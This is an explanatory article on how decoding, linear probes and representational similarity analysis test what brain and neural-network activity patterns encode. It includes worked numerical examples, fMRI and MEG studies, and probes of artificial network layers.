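# Probing classifiers and representational similarity analysis: how to test what neural representations encode

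## Activation patterns and two ways to ask what they encode

Probing classifiers and representational similarity analysis (RSA) are methods for finding out what activity in a brain or artificial neural network encodes. When a person reads a story or a language model processes a prompt, many small parts of the system respond, each by its own amount. Recording these responses produces a long list of unlabeled numbers. Researchers use both methods to try to connect such lists to properties people can name, such as whether the story was sad or whether a sentence's subject was plural.

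In decoding, the researcher picks a feature, trains a decoder (a classifier or a regression) on some of the recordings, and checks whether it can predict the feature from the others. A decoder for the activations of an artificial network is called a probe. RSA measures the distance between the responses to each pair of inputs and compares those distances with the ones that rival theories predict. Neuroscientists began using decoding in the early 2000s and RSA in 2008, and researchers who study artificial networks now use both.

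### From a response to a point in space

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into voxels, boxes of tissue a few millimetres across, and tracks blood oxygen in each. For about fifteen years, researchers mostly averaged the signal across a region's voxels and asked whether the region responded more to one kind of stimulus than to another. The cognitive neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe (2015) gave an example of what the average misses in *MVPA*, a lecture on multi-voxel pattern analysis for an MIT summer course. Her group had people read stories in which somebody causes harm, knowingly or not. In one, you cook with peanuts for a severely allergic cousin, and you either know about the allergy or don't. The two versions differ by a few words but get very different moral judgments.

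The study focused on the right temporoparietal junction, a patch of cortex that responds strongly when people think about other people's thoughts. Its average response was the same for both versions, but the pattern across its voxels differed. Saxe reported that the patterns for two sets of stories about knowing harm were more alike than the patterns for a set about knowing harm and a set about unknowing harm, although the stories had little else in common. The effect was tiny, but the group then found it again in two of its older data sets, collected before anyone there had thought of looking for patterns.

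An activation pattern is the list of all measured units' responses to one input. If each unit has its own axis, the list gives the coordinates of a point. With two voxels, the point can be plotted on paper, with the first voxel's response on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. *Canonical template tracking* (Palenciano, Senoussi and colleagues, 2023) introduces the idea with such a drawing. Nobody can draw the hundred axes needed for a hundred voxels, but distances between points and boundaries between groups of points work the same way. Saxe described the history of her field as a change in how people pictured fMRI data, first as an amount of activity, then as a map on the surface of the brain, and now as a point in voxel space. Once the data are points, any machine-learning technique for sets of points can be applied to them.

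Treating a pattern as a point in voxel space discards the voxels' positions in the head. Two voxels that touch are represented as a pair of axes, and so are two at opposite ends of a region. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, treat this spatial information as the first of several layers of detail that an analysis can remove. Timing is usually lost too, because the standard analysis reduces each unit's response to a stimulus to one number, often an average over several presentations. Patterns built this way would not reveal a code that relied on the precise timing of responses.

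### What the units are

The geometry is the same whatever the axes stand for, so the same methods work for both brains and artificial networks. But the axes differ greatly in how closely they correspond to the parts that carry out the computation.

By Saxe's figures, one voxel's signal reflects the blood supply of roughly 100,000 to 500,000 neurons. The signal is also slow. According to the review *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*, the blood response to a burst of neural activity typically lasts about three seconds in humans. Voxel patterns can distinguish stimuli only if the neurons that prefer one stimulus cluster slightly more in some voxels than in others, or if some coarser difference tracks the stimulus.

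It can be hard to tell which of these is going on, even in the primary visual cortex, one of the best-understood areas of the brain. Neurons there that prefer lines of a particular tilt sit together in columns, and decoders can read the tilt of a striped pattern from fMRI. Yet the columns are about as fine as the voxels, or finer, so the voxels should blur them. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, list three competing explanations for why decoding still works. Voxels may sample the columns slightly unevenly; the cortex's map of the visual field may have large-scale biases towards certain tilts; or the decoder may pick up responses to the edges of the striped patch.

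Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the weak magnetic fields that the brain's electrical currents produce outside the head. Its units are sensors, each of which picks up a mixture of activity from a wide stretch of brain. MEG therefore locates activity poorly, but it takes a new reading every few milliseconds, so a researcher can form a separate pattern for each moment after a picture appears and test when a feature becomes readable.

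In an artificial network, the units are the numbers that the network computes. Each layer computes new numbers from those of earlier layers, and the activations of one layer make up a pattern. Researchers can record every unit in a layer exactly, and the same input normally gives the same pattern each time. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a pattern for every token at every layer. To get a single pattern for a prompt, a researcher must therefore choose a layer and either pick a token or average over tokens. Results for one layer may not hold for the next.

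### Three meanings of "encodes"

Suppose a paper reports that some patterns encode emotional valence, meaning whether an event is good or bad for the person in it. This claim could mean three different things, and much of the disagreement about these methods comes from people treating evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

The weakest is that the patterns **carry information** about valence: seeing the pattern changes the odds on whether the story was a good one or a bad one. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, make this exact with entropy, written *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits. If *s* is the feature and *r* the pattern, the information that the pattern carries about the feature is

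*I*(*s*; *r*) = *H*(*s*) − *H*(*s* | *r*),

the uncertainty about the feature before seeing the pattern minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing by *H*(*s*) turns this into a score between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no feature that holds for half of the items, *H*(*s*) is 1 bit. If every pattern moves the odds to nine to one, in one direction or the other, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the score is 0.53.

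Information in this sense is easy to find. For example, a person's heart rate carries information about how anxious they are. What information a signal carries also depends on what else varies in the experiment. Pohl and colleagues imagine a study of apples in which the ripe ones tend to be red and the unripe ones green. A brain area that responds only to colour will carry information about ripeness, but will stop doing so once the experimenter adds apples that are green when ripe.

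A more demanding claim is that the feature is **linearly decodable**, meaning that a weighted sum of the units' responses predicts it better than chance on data not used in training. The test uses only weighted sums because, to a first approximation, a single neuron adds up its inputs with different weights, and so does a unit in the next layer of an artificial network. If a weighted sum is enough, one further step of processing could extract the feature, and neuroscientists often call such a feature "explicit" in the patterns. This approximation can understate or overstate what a neuron can do. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that single neurons can do more than add, but also that they receive input from only some of the cells a decoder has access to.

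The visual system illustrates the difference between these two claims. The signals leaving the retina contain all the information a person gets about an object by looking at it, including its category. But no weighted sum of those signals can reliably distinguish cats from dogs across changes in angle, distance and lighting. Later visual areas make the category linearly decodable by changing the format of the information. They add no information about the image, because each processing step can only preserve or lose it.

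Decoders therefore have two uses, which Pohl and colleagues distinguish. A decoder can measure how much information the patterns contain. A flexible decoder is best for this, and its result is a lower bound, since a better decoder or more data might find more. A decoder can also serve as a rough model of how the rest of the system reads the patterns. A flexible decoder is unsuitable for this second use because it may perform computations that the system never does.

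The strongest claim is that the system **uses** the feature, meaning that later processing takes it from these patterns and behaviour would differ if the patterns did. Because this claim is causal, testing it generally requires changing the activity and observing the effect. For example, electrically stimulating motion-sensitive neurons in a monkey's middle temporal area shifted the direction of motion the animal reported.

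Many neuroscientists have assumed that if a decoder can read information from a brain area, the brain uses that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false, using strong counterexamples. One involves the same middle temporal area, where most neurons respond to the direction of motion. In a human fMRI study, decoders read motion with 65% accuracy from the corresponding region and with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex, where fewer than half of the neurons are sensitive to motion. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly suggest that the primary visual cortex is more specialised for motion. In another experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people judged the shapes of objects, and decoders could read the shape category from two parts of the visual system. Decoding from one part worked on trials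 that people got right and failed on trials that they got wrong. Decoding from the other part did not follow people's answers in this way, so there is no sign that the shape information there drove their judgments.

Of the three claims, use and linear decodability each imply information, but neither implies the other. The retina's signals about objects, for example, are used, since everything a person recognises by sight passes through them, yet an object's category is not linearly decodable from them. The success or failure of a linear decoder is therefore weak evidence about use. Baker and colleagues place both linear decoding and RSA at the middle level. On their own, both methods describe what a system could easily read from its patterns, but not whether it does.

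### One hypothesis at a time, or several at once

Decoding and RSA start from the same points and differ mainly in the kind of question a researcher asks. In her lecture, Saxe explained that with a decoder, you think of a feature that a brain region might represent, test it, and then move on to another. For example, you might test whether the region distinguishes knowing from unknowing harm, and then whether it distinguishes good evidence for a belief from poor evidence. She discussed RSA under the name of its central object, the dissimilarity matrix, which is a table with one distance for every pair of items. She said that RSA "proposes a hypothesis space and tests the space as a whole".

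Her example was how people understand the emotions of others. One theory is that we place other people's feelings on two dimensions, valence and intensity. A rival theory is that we track many abstract facts about what happened to them, such as whether another person caused it and whether it will damage a relationship. Each theory predicts which stories should produce similar patterns, and the researcher can compare both predictions with the same recordings.

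Testing features one at a time might be unsatisfying here because unpleasant events are more often somebody's fault than pleasant ones are. A decoder for valence and a decoder for blame might both succeed, which would leave open which account better describes the region. RSA compares the accounts directly, but it tests each one as a whole. If the long list of facts fits best, the result does not show which of the facts were responsible. Saxe's slides describe much the same tradeoff. Decoding gives results for individual items and for the particular feature under test, but takes hypotheses one after another. Dissimilarity matrices allow a direct comparison of several hypotheses and reflect the overall structure of the patterns, but give less information about specific features. She added that decoding single items suffers more from noise than methods that average over many of them.

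The contrast is partly a matter of habit. Researchers can run RSA on a single feature, and Saxe's group trained a classifier to sort stories into twenty emotions at once. The classifier performed above chance in several regions, so their patterns differ in some way between the emotions. This didn't show much about what organises the differences, and Saxe introduced dissimilarity matrices at that point. Although RSA considers "the space as a whole", it compares only the accounts that somebody has written down. Saxe acknowledged that her group's long list of facts about events was everything they had been able to think of.

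### Four stories and two units

The differences between the methods are easier to follow in a made-up example small enough to work through by hand. It has four stories, which vary in valence and intensity, and a system with two units. The units could be voxels, sensors or units in a network layer.

| Story | What happens | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-intense | A swimmer is dragged out to sea | −2 | 1 |
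| Negative-mild | A man eats alone on a Sunday | −2 | −1 |
| Positive-intense | A runner wins a race she expected to lose | 2 | 1 |
| Positive-mild | A woman finds her favourite bench free | 2 | −1 |

Each number is a unit's response relative to its average over the four stories, so a negative value means a response weaker than that average. When plotted, the four patterns form the corners of a rectangle four steps wide and two steps high. Going from a negative story to a positive one of the same intensity shifts the pattern four steps along the first axis, while changing only the intensity shifts it two steps along the second.

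Real patterns are messier than these. Here each feature has its own unit, but in a brain or a large network most features affect many units and most units respond to several features. These patterns also contain no noise. If a scanner recorded the same person reading about the swimmer ten times, it would give ten different points, scattered around a position that the researcher could only estimate.

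## Decoding: testing one feature at a time

Decoding entered fMRI research through a dispute about how the brain represents faces and other objects. Brain scans had revealed one region on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds more to faces than to other things, and another that responds more to places. Some researchers thought these regions were specialised modules. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, proposed instead that every category of object evokes its own pattern of strong and weak responses across the whole underside of the lobe.

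### The split-half correlation test

To test this, the researchers showed six people pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes and bottles, as well as scrambled pictures. Each category appeared for 24 seconds in each of twelve scanning runs. The researchers estimated one pattern per category from the even-numbered runs and another from the odd-numbered runs. They then subtracted each voxel's mean response over all the categories, so that only differences between categories remained.

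If chairs have a distinct pattern, the chair pattern from the even runs should correlate more strongly with the chair pattern from the odd runs than with the shoe pattern from the odd runs. A comparison counted as correct when it did. Comparisons like this were correct 96% of the time, against 50% by chance. In a harder version, a category's pattern had to correlate more strongly with its counterpart than with the pattern for any of the seven other categories. It did so in 83% of cases, against 12.5% by chance.

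Next, for each pair of categories, the group removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two. Accuracy fell only to 94%. Even using only patterns from the small region that responds most strongly to faces, the group could identify what people were looking at with 83% accuracy, although the result for shoes was not reliably above chance. So information about a category extends well beyond the voxels that respond to it most. Haxby and colleagues went further and called the weak responses an integral part of the representation. The test can't establish that because it gives no evidence that the brain uses those responses to recognise anything.

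Saxe said in her MIT lecture that another limitation is that all such tests are binary. Each comparison shows only which of two correlations is larger. The 96% is the share of correct answers across people and pairs of categories, and does not measure how different chairs and shoes are. She also described the method as a special case of a more general one, and a little algebra shows the connection to linear classifiers.

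### From correlations to a linear decoder

The chair pattern from the even runs can serve as an unlabelled pattern **x**, and the chair and shoe patterns from the odd runs as templates. Subtracting each template's average over voxels and then dividing the result by its length gives **c** for chairs and **s** for shoes. The correlation of **x** with a template is a sum of voxel-by-voxel products, **c**·**x** or **s**·**x**, divided by a positive number that is the same for both. So **x** correlates more strongly with chairs exactly when (**c** − **s**)·**x** > 0. The test gives every voxel a weight, adds up the weighted responses and checks the sign of the total.

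A linear decoder follows the same rule, but its weights can come from any procedure. For a pattern with *n* units it computes

*score* = **w**·**x** + *b* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

and predicts one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. With two units, the patterns that score exactly zero form a line, the decision boundary. With more units they form a flat surface. The weights **w** set the direction of the boundary and the bias *b* shifts it. The score, or decision value, is graded, so it can also say something about single items.

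Allefeld and Haynes (2014) write in *Searchlight-based multi-voxel pattern analysis of fMRI by cross-validated MANOVA* that Cox and Savoy took the step from correlations to trained linear classifiers in 2003.

### A decoding analysis, step by step

In *Machine learning classifiers and fMRI*, Pereira, Mitchell and Botvinick (2009) work through a small example. A volunteer read seven words for tools and seven for buildings, and thought about each one while it was on the screen. She went through the list six times, which gave 84 trials, each with a pattern of about 16,000 voxels.

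The first step is to label the trials, say +1 for tools and −1 for buildings. The second is to find a **w** and a *b* that give the right signs, using only part of the data, here the 42 trials from rounds 1, 3 and 5. The decoder then predicts the labels of the other 42 trials. It got 65% of them right.

A separate test set is needed because a decoder with 16,000 weights and 42 training trials can almost always label every training trial correctly, even if the labels are random. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2017) demonstrate this problem, called overfitting, in *Decoding Dynamic Brain Patterns from Evoked Responses*. They recorded MEG while twenty people looked at pictures of 24 animate and 24 inanimate things, and trained a new decoder for each moment in time. On held-out trials, the decoders performed at chance until a picture appeared and rose above chance about 80 milliseconds later.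 When they tested the decoders on the training trials instead, accuracy was above chance even before the picture appeared.

Using half of the data for testing leaves less for training. Cross-validation avoids most of this loss. The researcher divides the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining part, repeats this until every part has served as the test set, and averages the accuracies. Brain recordings often come in natural parts, such as fMRI runs. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, a paper on a software package, reports a reanalysis of Haxby's data that left out one of the twelve runs at a time. Keeping runs whole matters for fMRI because the signal changes slowly. If neighbouring trials are split between the training and test sets, a decoder can succeed merely because they were recorded close together.

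The test data can also leak into training through the choice of voxels. Pereira and colleagues raised accuracy on the tools and buildings from 65% to 81% by keeping only the 200 voxels that individually predicted the category best. This is legitimate if the researcher picks the voxels again from each training set. Picking them once, from all the data, would let the test labels influence the decoder.

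The next question is whether the accuracy could be luck. With two equally common labels, guessing is like tossing a coin for each of *n* test items, and the probability of at least *k* correct answers is

*P*(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ (*n* choose *i*) × 0.5ⁿ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

Pereira and colleagues put this probability at about 2% for their result. The formula assumes that the test items are independent. Also, chance accuracy is not always 50%. If nine items in ten have the same label, a decoder that always predicts that label scores 90% without learning anything about the patterns.

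A permutation test makes fewer assumptions. The researcher shuffles the training labels, trains a new decoder on them and tests it as before, repeating this often thousands of times. This gives the range of accuracies to expect when the labels are unrelated to the data. The *p*-value is the share of these decoders that are at least as accurate as the one trained on the real labels. If the researcher tried several numbers of voxels and reported the best result, they should do the same for each shuffle, because the best of several results is more likely to be high by chance than a single result.

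### Four ways to choose the weights

All the common linear decoders make predictions in the same way. They differ in what they count as a good boundary.

The simplest method uses the **difference of class means**. If **m**₁ and **m**₂ are the average training patterns for the two labels, then **w** = **m**₁ − **m**₂, and *b* places the boundary halfway between them. Each new item gets the label of the nearer average. Haxby's test is a version of this with standardised patterns.

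**Linear discriminant analysis** also takes into account how the patterns scatter around their averages. Its weights are

**w** = **Σ**⁻¹(**m**₁ − **m**₂),

where the covariance matrix **Σ** records how much each unit varies among items with the same label, and which units vary together. This reduces the weight of noisy units and can cancel noise that units share. Suppose one sensor picks up the feature plus the wearer's heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the feature, so the second sensor gets a large weight although it carries no information about the feature by itself. For this reason, Grootswagers and colleagues warn against reading a map of weights as a map of where the information is. Estimating **Σ** also takes a lot of data, so with thousands of voxels researchers must first cut their number drastically.

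**Logistic regression** converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)), and picks the **w** and *b* that make the training labels most probable. Items on the wrong side of the boundary lower that probability the most, and items far on the correct side barely affect it. If a boundary separates the training items perfectly, scaling up **w** and *b* always improves the fit, so researchers usually add a penalty for large weights.

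A **support vector machine** finds the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side. Only the items nearest to the boundary determine its position. Since real patterns overlap, practical versions allow some items inside the margin or on the wrong side, with a penalty for each.

In the experience of Pereira and colleagues, logistic regression and support vector machines perform about equally well on fMRI data. On the MEG data of Grootswagers and colleagues, support vector machines and linear discriminant analysis both beat correlation classifiers. Pereira and colleagues saw no clear advantage for more flexible, nonlinear decoders in fMRI, probably because the data sets are so small.

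### Two features from the same four patterns

In the made-up system with two units, one set of weights reads valence and another reads intensity. Both decoders have *b* = 0.

| Story | Pattern | Score with **w** = (1, 0) | Score with **w** = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-intense | (−2, 1) | −2 | 1 |
| Negative-mild | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Positive-intense | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Positive-mild | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 |

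The sign of the score gives every story's valence with the first weights and its intensity with the second. Both decoders are 100% accurate, so their accuracy doesn't reflect the fact that the positive and negative stories lie four steps apart and the intense and mild ones only two.

Learning the weights from training data can go wrong even without noise. Suppose you leave out the positive-mild story and use the difference of class means to learn intensity. The two intense stories average (0, 1), and the only remaining mild story is at (−2, −1). This gives **w** = (2, 2) and *b* = 2, so the left-out story scores 2 × 2 + 2 × (−1) + 2 = 4 and is wrongly classified as intense. The error occurs because the only mild story in the training set was also negative, so the decoder's weights mix valence with intensity. By symmetry, the method gets intensity wrong for each of the four stories when that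 story is left out, but it gets valence right every time. A support vector machine gets both features right because the widest margin between the classes in the three remaining stories still runs along the correct axis. Real experiments have many more items, but the same problem can arise when the tested feature is correlated with a stronger one in the training set.

Some features of these stories are beyond any linear decoder, even though the patterns identify every story perfectly. One such feature puts positive-intense and negative-mild in one group and the other two stories in the other. Each group occupies two opposite corners of a rectangle, so its two scores add up to 2*b* whatever the weights. To separate the groups, a decoder would have to give one group two positive scores and the other group two negative scores, which is impossible because the sums must be equal.

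### New items, or new recordings of old ones

Held-out data can be new recordings of items that were in the training set, or recordings of items that weren't in it. Pereira's volunteer saw the same fourteen words in every round, so the decoder was trained and tested on the same words. It could have reached 65% by learning which words' patterns go with the label "tool", without finding anything that tools have in common. A decoder might also have done well on repeats if the fourteen words had been split into two arbitrary groups.

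To rule this out, the researcher has to leave whole items out of the training data. Grootswagers and colleagues showed each picture 32 times. In their main analysis, they put all the trials with a given picture, such as the car, in the test set and trained the decoder on the other pictures. When they instead divided the trials at random, accuracy was higher, mostly in the early part of the response, when the visual system processes simple features of the image. The difference roughly shows how much the decoder gains from recognising individual pictures. Any above-chance accuracy on new pictures must come from something that the animate ones tend to share.

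A decoder that works on new animals may be detecting something other than animacy, such as an outline that animals share. Testing on left-out items can't rule out a property that goes with the label throughout the collection. That requires items chosen to separate the property from the label, or a test on a different kind of item. Haxby and colleagues did the latter with data from an earlier study, matching responses to photographs of faces, houses and chairs with responses to line drawings of them. They got 96% of comparisons right, even without the voxels that responded most to either of the categories being compared. This rules out explanations based on the brightness or contrast of the photographs, but not those based on shape, which a drawing of a house shares with a photograph of one.

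### Probes for artificial networks

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied linear decoders to the layers of artificial networks and called them "probes". Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, credits similar earlier work to Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 trained classifiers to predict grammatical and other properties from word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems.

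Among other networks, Alain and Bengio studied ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They recorded the trained network's activations after each of its sixteen blocks of layers and trained a separate probe on each block's activations to predict the category. Each probe was a form of logistic regression with one set of weights per category. Training the probes did not change the network, and Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers placed at different points.

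At the input, the probe was wrong on 99% of new images, close to guessing. The error was 94% after the first block and fell at almost every later block, reaching 31% after the last. The comparison is not entirely fair to the early blocks, because later probes had more numbers to work with. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each block's activations over positions in the image, which left a few hundred numbers per image early on and 2,048 at the end. But the error also fell across the six blocks with 1,024 numbers each, from 77% to 51%.

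As in the visual system, later stages can improve only the format of the information. Alain and Bengio attribute the improvement to the network's training. The network's last step is a linear classifier, so training pushes the layer before it towards patterns that a linear classifier can separate. Training does not directly require this of earlier layers. They regard the improvement there as a by-product, and say that its regularity surprised them and deserves further study.

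In their experiment with a small network for handwritten digits, a probe on the raw image had an error of 8%. Probes on some of the network's layers had an error of 2% before training, when the weights were still random. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned the feature.

Alain and Bengio also probed for the same categories that the network was trained to predict. Researchers who study language models usually probe for other features, such as a word's part of speech in a network trained to judge whether a review is favourable. The explanation based on the final layer doesn't apply to such features, and there is no general reason to expect them to become easier to decode in deeper layers. A probe trained on labels that weren't used to train the network can also learn a task that the network never performs.

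### What above-chance accuracy supports

Allefeld and Haynes state that classification above chance is possible if and only if the patterns for the different labels have different distributions. If the decoder is linear, success also shows that a weighted sum is enough to exploit the difference. If the test items are new, success shows that the difference extends beyond the training items. Accuracy depends on noise and the amount of training data as well as on the patterns, so 70% in one experiment and 60% in another doesn't necessarily mean that the first system encodes the feature more strongly.

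A decoder can distinguish many labels above chance even if the brain region encodes only one feature. Saxe's group could tell twenty emotions apart above chance, but a region that encodes only whether an event is good or bad could also allow above-chance accuracy. If ten of the emotions are pleasant and ten unpleasant, a decoder that reads the valence correctly and then guesses among the ten that fit will be right 10% of the time, twice the chance level of 5%. If the region encodes valence in fine gradations, and each emotion has a different degree of it, a decoder could even identify all twenty perfectly from that single dimension, provided there is little noise.

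The decoder's errors are more informative than its overall accuracy. In the region that encodes only whether an emotion is good or bad, the decoder would confuse pleasant emotions with one another but never with unpleasant ones. Pereira and colleagues therefore recommend training a decoder for every pair of labels and tabulating the accuracies, which often reveals groups of categories that are hard to tell apart. In Haxby's eight-way results, identification was perfect for faces, houses and scrambled pictures, but only 67% for bottles and for scissors.

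## Representational similarity analysis: testing whole accounts against each other

A researcher can build a rough representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) by training a decoder for every pair of labels and tabulating the accuracies, since labels that are easy to tell apart must have well-separated patterns. In RSA, researchers usually measure the distances between patterns directly, without a decoder.

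### A distance for every pair

The researcher first estimates one activity pattern for each item, or for each group of items treated as one condition, and then computes a distance between every pair of patterns. With *n* patterns there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four stories give 6 distances and twenty emotions give 190.

For the made-up system with two units, the squared Euclidean distance between patterns **x** and **y** is

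*d*² = (*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)².

The negative-intense story is at (−2, 1) and the negative-mild one at (−2, −1), so their squared distance is 0² + 2² = 4. From negative-intense to positive-intense, at (2, 1), it is 4² + 0² = 16, and to positive-mild, at (2, −1), it is 4² + 2² = 20. Doing this for all pairs gives the full RDM:

| | Negative-intense | Negative-mild | Positive-intense | Positive-mild |
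|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-intense | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Negative-mild | 4 | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| Positive-intense | 16 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Positive-mild | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The rows and columns of an RDM are stories rather than units, so it can be used to compare systems whose units don't correspond. One person's voxels don't line up with another's, and neither set lines up with the units of a language model, but if both people and the model process the same stories, their RDMs have the same rows and columns. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call this the "representational dissimilarity trick". Without it, researchers would have to work out which voxels correspond to which units, which generally takes a separate data set.

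### What each distance ignores

Euclidean distance changes with any difference between patterns, including a difference in overall level. If one story is more gripping than the others and raises activity across the whole region, its pattern will move away from theirs even if the relative responses of the voxels stay the same. Euclidean distance also weights every unit equally, so a noisy voxel counts as much as a reliable one.

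Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation of the two patterns across units. The correlation subtracts each pattern's own average and divides by its spread, so this distance ignores both the overall level of activity and the strength of the pattern. This is useful for a researcher who wants to know what the pattern adds to the region's average response, but it can also discard information that the system encodes. In the four-story example, unit 1 responds less than unit 2 to both negative stories and more than unit 2 to both positive ones. The two negative patterns therefore have a distance of 0 from each other, as do the two positive ones, while every negative pattern has a distance of 2 from every positive one. The RDM no longer shows any difference in intensity. The example is extreme because a correlation across only two units can only be 1 or −1, but even with more units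 the measure discards any feature that affects only the overall level.

Mahalanobis distance takes the noise into account. It is the Euclidean distance after rescaling the space so that the noise is equally large in every direction, and its square is

*d*² = (**x** − **y**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **y**),

where **Σ** is the noise covariance matrix that also appears in linear discriminant analysis. Suppose that repeated readings of the same story scatter with a variance of 4 in unit 1 and 1 in unit 2, independently of each other. The squared distances of 16 then shrink to 4, the squared distances of 4 stay as they are, and those of 20 become 8. Valence and intensity now separate the stories equally well. What this measure ignores is the raw size of a difference. It registers only how large the difference is relative to the noise. If the noise is Gaussian and the same for every item, a larger Mahalanobis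 distance means that a linear decoder can distinguish the pair more accurately.

However, **Σ** is hard to estimate when there are many units. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, recommend pulling the estimate towards a simpler matrix, such as one that contains only each unit's own variance. In their tests, dividing each unit's responses by its noise level was always better than not correcting for noise, and using the full matrix sometimes improved the results further and never made them worse. Noise also inflates all three distances when they are computed from a single set of patterns. Cross-validated distances avoid this inflation.

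### From a theory to a fit

The third step is to build a model RDM for each theory. If the theory is that a region distinguishes good events from bad ones and nothing else, the model RDM has a 0 for every pair of stories with the same valence and a 1 for every other pair. Model RDMs can also come from people's ratings of the items, how often people confuse them, or a layer of an artificial neural network.

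The fourth step is to correlate the model RDM with the measured one, using each pair of items once. In the example, the six measured distances average 13.33 and the six predictions of the valence model average 0.67. The Pearson correlation uses the deviations from these averages:

| Stories differ in | Number of pairs | Squared distance | Deviation | Model | Deviation | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
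| Intensity only | 2 | 4 | −9.33 | 0 | −0.67 | 6.22 |
| Valence only | 2 | 16 | 2.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Both | 2 | 20 | 6.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.22 |

Since there are two pairs of each kind, the products add up to 2 × (6.22 + 0.89 + 2.22) = 18.67. The squared deviations add up to 277.33 for the measured distances and 1.333 for the model, so

*r* = 18.67 / √(277.33 × 1.333) = 0.97.

The correlation is below 1 because the model predicts the same distance for the pairs at distance 16 and the pairs at distance 20. A model RDM for intensity alone would have a negative correlation, although a decoder recovers intensity from these patterns perfectly.

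Using a Pearson correlation assumes that the measured distances rise linearly with the predicted ones. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) questions this assumption for brain data, because nobody knows exactly how distances between patterns of neural activity translate into distances between fMRI patterns. It recommends comparing only the order of the distances, using Kendall's tau-a. Each pair of entries in the RDM scores +1 if the model and the data put them in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and 0 if either has a tie. Tau-a is the average of these scores. Six distances give 15 pairs. The valence model matches the data on 8 of them and has ties in the other 7, so its tau-a is 8/15, or 0.53.

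Tau-a does not reward a model for predicting ties, which matters when comparing a crude theory with a detailed one. Nili and colleagues simulated noisy data for twelve people from a known set of distances between 92 images. When they used Spearman's correlation, a more common rank measure, two simple models that only sorted the images into categories scored higher than the model that had generated the data. With tau-a, the true model scored higher than both.

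### Comparing models and reading the noise ceiling

A significant correlation between a model RDM and the data shows that the region and the model share some information about the items, which is also true of many wrong models. Items that are physically very alike tend to produce similar patterns in almost any system, so even RDMs from very different representations usually correlate positively. Schütt and colleagues use the term "single-model-significance fallacy" for the mistake of stopping at a significant correlation.

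Comparing models with each other is more informative. The researcher computes how much better one model fits than the other for each person in the study, then tests whether the differences consistently favor one model. This supports a conclusion about new people who see the same items, but not about new items, because the winning model might fit better only on the stories or pictures chosen. In one simulation, Schütt and colleagues created two models that were equally good across 1,000 items and gave each simulated experiment a small sample of them. Tests that allowed only for differences between people were supposed to declare a false winner 5% of the time, but with forty people they did so 60% of the time. Adding people made the problem worse, because it measured more precisely the differences caused by the chance selection of items. Schütt and colleagues propose resampling both people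 and items many times to see how much the difference between the models varies.

Even the correct model would not reach a correlation of 1 with noisy data, so researchers also estimate the noise ceiling, the fit that the correct model could be expected to reach. Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for it. The upper bound is the average correlation between each person's RDM and the RDM that fits everyone's data best, which is roughly the average of all the individual RDMs. No model can do better on average, but this bound overestimates the ceiling because each person's noise is part of the average. The lower bound is the average correlation between each person's RDM and the average of everyone else's. It underestimates the ceiling because an average over a limited number of people is itself noisy.

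If the best model falls clearly below the ceiling, it misses structure in the data, and the next step is to look for a better model. If it reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, the model may still have flaws that can't be detected with these data, so the priority is better measurements.

### Twenty emotions and three theories

The emotion study that Saxe presented in her lecture, *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features* (Skerry and Saxe, 2015), used most of these steps. Twenty-two people read 200 short stories while being scanned, ten stories for each of twenty emotions. In one story, an airline loses a traveller's luggage, including her camping gear, and refuses to pay for it. After each story, the reader pressed a button to rate how intense the character's experience was.

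Skerry and Saxe began by decoding valence. They tested whether a classifier could distinguish three pleasant emotions (excited, joyful and proud) from three unpleasant ones (devastated, disappointed and annoyed) in stories it had not been trained on. Chance was 50%, and the classifier was right 61% of the time in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and 60% in the middle medial prefrontal cortex, two neighbouring areas on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Their decoders also performed above chance on all twenty emotions, but a single dimension could produce that result, so they used RSA to find out what organised the patterns.

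They added a third theory to the two from Saxe's lecture. The first describes emotions by their valence and intensity (which psychologists call arousal), and the second by abstract facts about events. The third treats every emotion as a mixture of six basic ones: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. They listed 38 event features for the second theory, such as whether somebody brought the situation about on purpose. A separate group of 250 people rated the stories online. Averaging their ratings over the ten stories for each emotion made the emotion a point in a space with 2, 6 or 38 dimensions, depending on the theory. The Euclidean distances between these points formed the three model RDMs.

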